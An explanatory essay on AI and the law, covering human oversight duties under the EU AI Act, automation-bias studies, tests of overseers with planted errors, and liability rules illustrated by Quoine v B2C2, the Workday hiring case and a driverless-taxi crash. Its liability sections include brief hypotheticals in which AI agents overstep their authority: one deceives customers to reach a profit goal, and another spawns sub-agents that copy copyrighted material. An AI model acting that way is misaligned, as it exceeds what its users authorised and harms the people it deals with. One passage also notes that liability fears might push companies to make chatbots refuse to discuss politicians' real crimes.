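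A machine's reasons can work this way only if the organisation commits to them. A lender that gives "length of employment" as a reason for refusing a loan should have to reconsider once the applicant has been in her job longer, or explain what else has changed. Otherwise the lender is not bound by the reason it gave, and the next version of its model may use different criteria.

Machines have one advantage here, because a regulator can rerun a model as often as it likes with one fact changed, whereas nobody can recreate the exact conditions in which an official made a decision. The regulator could take a sample of refused applicants, change the fact given as the first reason on each notice, and see how many would now get the loan. After that change, the first lender's model would approve every applicant who had both a new job and a new address, and the second lender's model would approve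 none of them, although the two lenders' notices were identical.

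## Does a human in the loop solve the problem?

Lawmakers can avoid many of these difficulties by keeping a person involved in the decision. There is a good case for a human oversight requirement, a legal duty to have someone who can understand, correct or stop an AI system.

Existing law still works when a human is in the loop. If a licensed doctor considers and signs each prescription renewal, nobody has to decide whether software can be a practitioner. If a tax officer reads the file before a letter goes out, the decision involves the mental process that the Australian judges found missing in Pintarich's case. A legislature can also pass a single requirement for human review much faster than it can revise thousands of rules about drivers, doctors and officials.

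Keeping a human in the loop also means that someone can answer for the result. A patient or a disciplinary panel can ask the doctor for her reasons. Many people care about this for its own sake. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

The practical argument for a human in the loop is that people and machines make different mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that a driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one at night, while an AI system can fail when a task differs slightly from its training. Suppose a program misses 5 per cent of dangerous drug combinations and a pharmacist working alone misses 10 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.5 per cent of the combinations get past both.

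### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education as high-risk.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output in any case, halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar, and "remain aware" that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm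 a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so having someone supervise many decisions at once could be enough for some uses. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

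None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the new dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies needed to check compliance.

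### Why it is hard to watch a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. Green describes two kinds of error that result: people fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they follow its advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Both make the pharmacist's mistakes depend on the program's, so the earlier arithmetic no longer holds. If she stops looking for combinations that the program hasn't flagged, she may miss 60 per cent of the ones it misses, instead of 10 per cent. Then 3 per cent of dangerous combinations get past both her and the program, six times as many as before.

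Attention also fades when there is rarely anything to find. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. If a program errs once in 500 cases, a reviewer who checks 100 cases a day will see about one error a week. As the program improves, she gets less practice at spotting its errors, and her own skill at the task may decline.

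### What the studies found

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He found little evidence that people could provide the oversight these policies call for. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did depart from algorithms' advice, but often by detaining people whom the algorithm would have released. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

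Green concluded that oversight policies create a "false sense of security" and help agencies justify poor algorithms. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit this evidence to public review.

The most systematic evidence from that period is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at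 judging when to trust the AI.

Those experiments used AI that is now old, but a newer study fits the pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions about skin disease. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer, with citations to medical sources, and could change their own. The table compares the study's results with those of two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. The figure for AI alone in the last row is calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.

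| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Answering questions on skin disease | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

The physicians improved a great deal, but the AI would have done better without them. A regulator might still keep them, because these figures measure average accuracy and oversight may be meant to prevent a rare disaster.

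For that purpose, what people do when the machine is wrong matters more. In 48 cases in the skin study, a physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways. But the result gives reason not to assume that more explanation improves oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased advice.

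Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the 12-point average. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it left doctors vulnerable to bad recommendations.

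A specific warning seems to work better than general awareness. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 doctors. Some saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors without these cues (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, this leaves much of the checking to other models, and if all three share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green beside a wrong recommendation.

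### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. In the other, AI sorted the images by risk, then one radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk and two read the rest. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

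Radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for those without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings, which are often more dangerous, were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but chance could explain the difference. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI procedure cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

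The Swedish trial's result is consistent with the meta-analysis, in which people also did better with AI than without it. The trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added or how often they corrected the AI. In another screening trial that the same review describes, AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists. The Swedish result is therefore stronger evidence for giving radiologists AI than for relying on them to catch the AI's errors.

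#### Why the results differ

Task design probably explains part of the contrast with the doctors in Pakistan. They received a complete recommendation, which they could simply accept. The Swedish software mostly directed the radiologists' attention, and they still had to examine the image. Some other screening programmes do more to keep the radiologists' judgement separate from the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. An image with a high enough AI risk score then went to a joint discussion, even when neither radiologist had selected it.

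The human in the loop also needs enough time, although time alone isn't sufficient. A physician who has to approve 400 renewals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and a commander who has already launched an autonomous weapon may have no chance to intervene. But the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice. The Swedish procedure saved time on the lower-risk images and kept a second reader for the others.

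It also helps if the person has information that the machine lacks. Doctors who diagnose from a written case have the same text as the AI, so they can contribute only better reasoning. A doctor on a ward can also see that the patient is grey and sweating. The physicians who check Utah's AI renewals are closer to the doctors with a written case, since they rely on information that the program gathered.

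Human reviewers may benefit even from direct access to the same evidence the AI used. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists could examine the tissue themselves. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but the researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist did harm by adopting its error. The pathologists kept checking the tissue even though the AI was rarely wrong, at least for the length of the trial.

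### Blame without control

A person who can't reliably catch the machine's errors can still take the blame for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. According to Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, her cases include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

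The Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise Herzberg. The driver was partly to blame, because she had been watching a television show on her phone. But Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, leaving her alone for hours to watch a system that seldom needed her to intervene. Elish's argument doesn't excuse the driver, but it explains why punishing her alone leaves the conditions for the next accident in place.

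Observers may be inclined to blame the human anyway. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports experiments in which people held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when her teammate was an AI system than when it was another human.

Crootof and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate the combined system, instead of adding a person to a machine and assuming that the result has the strengths of both. They want legislators to state what the person is there to do. Someone who is meant to correct errors needs time, information and the power to overrule the machine. Someone whose job is to hear a claimant's story and treat her with respect may do it well without being more accurate than the program. Poor results in error-catching experiments therefore don't count against every reason for having a human present.

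Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid, and find better models in the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. American law limits the hours that train crews may work, for example, and operators of nuclear reactors practise emergencies on simulators. Rules like these address the conditions under which attention fails. The final AI Act has a weakness related to the draft's. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that, by focusing on the companies that provide AI, the Act neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn a hospital about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many cases each doctor must check in an hour.

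### Testing the oversight itself

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test oversight. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is quick and inexpensive, and it would catch an employer that had done nothing. But every doctor in the Pakistan trial would have passed the training item.

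Checklists may nevertheless become the normal way to assess human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into practical checks. Seven of them cover human agency and oversight, including one to confirm that an operator can take control at any time. All seven examine procedures or features rather than measuring whether people notice errors.

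The alternative is an experiment with planted errors. Suppose a benefits office gives its caseworkers 1,000 automated decisions, 50 of which the testers have made wrong. The caseworkers correct 40 of the 50, but they also overturn 19 of the 950 correct decisions, or 2 per cent. In real use the program errs in only one case in 100, so at these rates the caseworkers would correct 80 errors in 10,000 decisions and introduce 198 new ones. A tester who counted only the planted errors would miss the correct decisions that were overturned. These new errors might be acceptable if overturning a decision only leads to a second look, but not if it stops somebody's payments.

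The experiment also makes errors five times as common as they are in real use, which probably makes the caseworkers more alert. The testers would need 5,000 cases to include 50 errors at the true rate. Airport security services reduce this problem by inserting images of fictitious weapons into real X-ray scans during ordinary shifts. A benefits office could do the same with fictitious files, as long as it removed them before any payment went out. Planting errors regularly would also help keep staff attentive, so the office could rely on the result only if it kept planting them.

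Other limits are harder to remove. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and an obvious mistake is much easier to catch than a wrong answer with a convincing citation. Some errors have no agreed definition, as Langer and colleagues point out about fairness. The results may not carry over to new staff, new software or a heavier workload. Repeated experiments are also expensive for a small company.

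Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Where a missed error could kill someone or leave a family without income, regulators should require the experiment even if every item on the checklist is met. They would also have to decide how many planted errors an overseer must catch, because Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without setting a figure.

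## Who is responsible when the decision-maker has no intentions?

It is unfair to blame an overseer who had no real chance of catching a program's error. But a court may find it hard to blame anyone else, because many legal wrongs depend on what somebody intended, knew or recklessly ignored. A salesman commits fraud only if he knows that what he says is false or doesn't care whether it is true. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives two more examples, from American law. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Copyright infringement doesn't require intent, but a court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful.

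Suppose a car dealer's chatbot tells a customer that a used car has never been in a crash when it has, and she overpays by $4,000. If a salesman had knowingly told her the same thing, she could sue him for fraud. Here nobody has committed fraud, even though her loss is the same, because the chatbot has no knowledge in the legal sense, the dealer never told it to say this, and the developer had never heard of the car.

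She may still win if she sues for a wrong that requires only carelessness. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a customer about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*).

The gap is wider when a system does more by itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer sells a tool with many lawful uses, and nobody can sue a program.

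### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known case about a program's lack of a state of mind is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those offers. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing them.

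Six days later, few offers were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. By then the best offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had also run out of prices to work from. Maxime Boonen, who wrote the program, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether; the market price was about 0.04.

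In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. The exchange, Quoine, cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made a completed order irreversible.

Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody on either side knew about these trades when the programs made them.

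Four of the five judges decided the contract claim in B2C2's favour. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at what the programmer knew between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a buyer. They accepted that he had not. He had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority also thought the customers' mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of the contract.

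The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He objected that the majority's test left out the market conditions on the day, which are normally central to deciding whether somebody recognised a mistake. Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have thought if he had known the circumstances. B2C2 had largely answered that question the next morning, when it sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody had shown that cancelling would harm an outsider who had relied on the trades.

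The majority considered this kind of test artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms. Firms on an exchange need to know that completed trades will stand, but the majority's test would work badly for software that learns. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes the contract. A developer who trains a trading agent on millions of past deals may not know what it will charge in an empty market. The less a firm understands its software, the safer it could be from a claim that it knew of a mistake. Mance's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the software works, though judges would find it harder to apply to a price twice the market rate than to one 250 times as high.

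### Judging the people, or judging the driving

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts could presume a program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of searching for its state of mind. Courts could also ask whether the people who designed, supplied and used the program took reasonable care. A company that trains a language model would have to choose its data carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and respond to new problems. A user who publishes the output would have to check it. Replacing a human worker with a program would not reduce the care that anyone owes.

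Ayres and Balkin's best argument concerns why intent matters in law. If people were liable for every innocent error about a politician, they might not dare to criticise one. A program has no liberty to protect and no fear of being sued, but the company that runs it does fear being sued, and might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians' crimes, including real ones. Ayres and Balkin reduce this danger by making the company liable for careless design, not for every false statement.

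A test of care still leaves some injured people without compensation. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had shown neither negligence nor the recklessness that a public figure must prove.

Developers may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that this puts responsibility in the wrong place. Blycha and colleagues add that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. The maker of a self-driving car can foresee that the car may hit a cyclist, even if no engineer could have predicted the calculation that led to the crash. This is a good answer, but the cyclist still has to prove that the maker was careless.

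William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, would remove that burden by holding the "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and making the manufacturer pay when the computer breaches it. If the car ran a red light, the injured person wouldn't need an expert to explain the code. Jurors could judge the car's driving as they have judged human driving for a century. The British Act also makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives, but through regulators rather than lawsuits.

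The main objection to Widen and Koopman's rule is that, like other criteria based on human drivers, it gives the maker no reason to do better than a person. The rule also needs an established human standard, which exists for driving but not for screening ten thousand job applications in an hour.

### Asking whether the product was defective

Under strict product liability, even a careful maker pays for harm caused by a defective product. The argument is that the maker profits from the product, knows most about it, and can spread the cost through its prices. But "defective" is hard to define for software that makes decisions. Many American courts require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which brings back much of the expense of proving negligence.

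The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, expressly including software, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability a product has to keep learning after sale, so a carmaker can't defend itself simply by showing that a car was safe when it left the factory.

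The directive's rules on evidence may matter more than its definition of a defect. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
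- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, injury and damage to certain property and data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not have helped the customers in Quoine or a rejected job applicant. Companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. For a system that learns after sale, courts will have to decide how much its maker could have discovered by testing.

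### Agents and the Workday case

In law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. If courts treated software as the agent of the company that uses it, the company would be liable for what the software does, much as an employer is liable for what a driver does. That seems fair when the company has chosen to delegate the work.

However, American agency law currently treats a program as a tool, and the analogy with a human agent leaves open what the company authorised. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million from a $100,000 investment by selling goods online. If the agent does this by deceiving customers, the user can say he never authorised deception. Kolt also doubts that incentives and monitoring, the usual ways to control human agents, will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can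 interpret.

The most closely watched American case about a legal agent concerns a software company, Workday, rather than its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software. Employers rejected him every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and it doesn't always require intent. An employer can be liable for "disparate impact" if its selection method disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification.

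*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) follows the case. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She reasoned that Workday's software takes part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants across the country to join the age claim. Workday's software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

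Workday's strongest objection is that an employer hardly seems to control screening rules it can't inspect. Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control an agent, even if it rarely uses that right, and that employers can switch features off, audit the results and overrule a rejection. The right to overrule each decision is better evidence of control than the right to cancel the contract, which a customer has with almost any supplier. A lawyer is a client's agent even though the client can't direct the lawyer's professional judgement. Chang would exclude vendors that only supply a tool, such as a database that doesn't score anyone.

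In March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial, arguing that the age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. In June the court ruled that Workday must face claims over its screening tools, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). FMG Law reports that these include disability claims based on proxies, such as gaps in employment that may reflect an illness. These rulings let the claims go forward but don't establish that the software discriminates.

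### Duties or legal personhood for the machine

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Developers would design an agent to refuse an illegal order, as a loyal but honest employee would. This could prevent harm, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. It would also give courts a standard of lawful conduct for the agent, even when no person intended the crime. But an agent that owns nothing could not compensate anyone it harmed, and testers would have to establish that it obeys vague laws as well as precise ones.

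Legal personhood would let an AI system own property, make contracts and be sued. The case for it is strongest when an agent earns money for years after its creator has vanished. A law could require such an agent to register and keep a fund to pay claims. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent in which a slave, who wasn't a legal person, could trade with a fund that his master let him manage. People he dealt with could generally claim from the master only up to the fund's value, but could claim in full if the master had ordered the transaction.

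The precedent also shows the danger of legal personhood, because a company could give its riskiest program a small fund and leave victims to bear any losses beyond it. Idaho and Utah have already barred personhood for AI. Corporations act through people. Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that other nonhuman legal persons, such as temple idols, have also always had human officeholders whom the authorities can question and replace. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, conclude that courts can get the practical benefits of personhood by attributing an AI system's conduct to people. That seems right as long as there is a person to attribute it to.

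### One crash under each rule

A driverless taxi turns across the path of a cyclist at dusk and badly injures her. She had the right of way, and her losses come to $2 million. The driving system detected her but wrongly predicted that she would slow down. One company made the car and its software, and another runs the taxi service. Both followed good industry practice, and neither knew of the fault. In the table, each rule is treated as the only one available to her.

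| Rule | Who probably bears the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fault requires intent, knowledge or recklessness | The cyclist | Nobody had the required state of mind |
| Makers and users must take reasonable care | The cyclist | Both companies were careful |
| The computer owes a human driver's duty | The maker | A careful driver would have given way |
| Strict product liability | The maker | People are entitled to expect a car to give way |
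| The software is the operator's agent | The operator | It answers for its agent's bad driving |
| The AI has duties but no rights | The cyclist | The AI broke its duty but owns nothing |
| The AI is a legal person with $500,000 of insurance | The insurer pays $500,000 and the cyclist bears $1.5 million | Nobody else is liable |

If the maker had ignored two earlier near misses of the same kind, it would also have to pay under the reasonable-care rule. It might object to paying under strict liability because its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. That is a good reason to allow the cars on the road, but a poor one for making this cyclist pay for the crash while everyone else benefits.

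The human-driver rule suits this crash best. The cyclist can prove her claim with a video, and the cost falls on the company that can correct the prediction in every car. If the operator pays as principal, it must recover the money from the maker, which its contract may not allow. Product liability would still be needed for faults unrelated to driving, such as a battery fire. Britain addresses delays in compensation separately, with a 2018 statute designed to make the car's insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

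### Assurance evidence in court

The human-driver rule mostly keeps the maker's test records out of the dispute, but claims that the maker was careless or the system was defective depend on them. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. The cyclist's lawyers would ask for the safety case, the test results and any reports of near misses, and experts would explain them to the jury. The maker could use the same documents to show how careful it had been.

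An honest safety case can therefore hurt the company that wrote it in court. Suppose an engineer had recorded a doubt about the system's predictions for cyclists at dusk, and managers had accepted it as a residual risk. An expert reviewer would want that doubt in writing, but the cyclist's lawyer would use it to argue that the company knew of the risk. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the fuel tank of its Pinto car. The court pointed to evidence that Ford had learned of the danger through crash tests and had weighed the cost of a remedy against human lives. Engineering always involves some weighing of cost against risk, so a company may be tempted to write less of it down.

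It can also route its testing through lawyers. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its internal bias tests, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants, because the customers own it under their contracts. The applicants may be able to get that data by approaching the employers separately.

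The ruling follows ordinary rules on privilege, but it can keep the most useful evidence about a hiring program hidden from the people the program rejected. Legislators could require certain tests and make the results available to courts, while protecting engineers' candid opinions. American law on air crashes already makes a similar distinction. Lawyers in a damages suit can't use the federal investigators' official report on the cause, but they can use the facts the investigators collected.

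A company's public statements about safety can also become evidence. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Blycha and colleagues see the case as a test of how much protection an AI provider must build in.

#### Should approval protect the maker?

A maker whose product has passed an official review can argue that a jury, which sees one injured person, should not overrule experts who considered all the patients or road users the product would benefit. If every jury could set its own standard, a company might satisfy the regulator and still not know what the law requires.

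American law accepts this argument for some products. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest form of approval, blocks most state-law damages claims about a device's safety. In 1996 it had refused similar protection to a device cleared through the less demanding 510(k) route. Most AI devices in radiology were cleared through 510(k), so their makers generally can't rely on this protection. Under a federal statute, meeting a safety standard doesn't exempt a car manufacturer from ordinary liability. A manufacturer may have a defence if a claim conflicts with federal policy, but there is no federal standard yet for how a car drives itself.

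Approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. The FAA certified the 737 MAX although key engineers at the agency didn't know how far Boeing had extended the power of the plane's flight-control software. Shielding approved products from liability would have left the families of the crash victims to bear the losses from that failure. It would also give makers less reason to look for faults after approval, when most evidence of rare faults first appears.

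Approval should therefore normally count as evidence of care without ending the case. The argument for letting approval shield the maker from liability is stronger if the regulator examined the particular risk that caused the harm, the maker disclosed everything it knew, and the approved version was still in use. The maker should have to prove all of this, since it holds the records. In the taxi crash, a general approval of the driving system would not be enough. The maker would have to show that the authority had considered the system's predictions about cyclists at dusk and accepted the risk that those predictions would be wrong.
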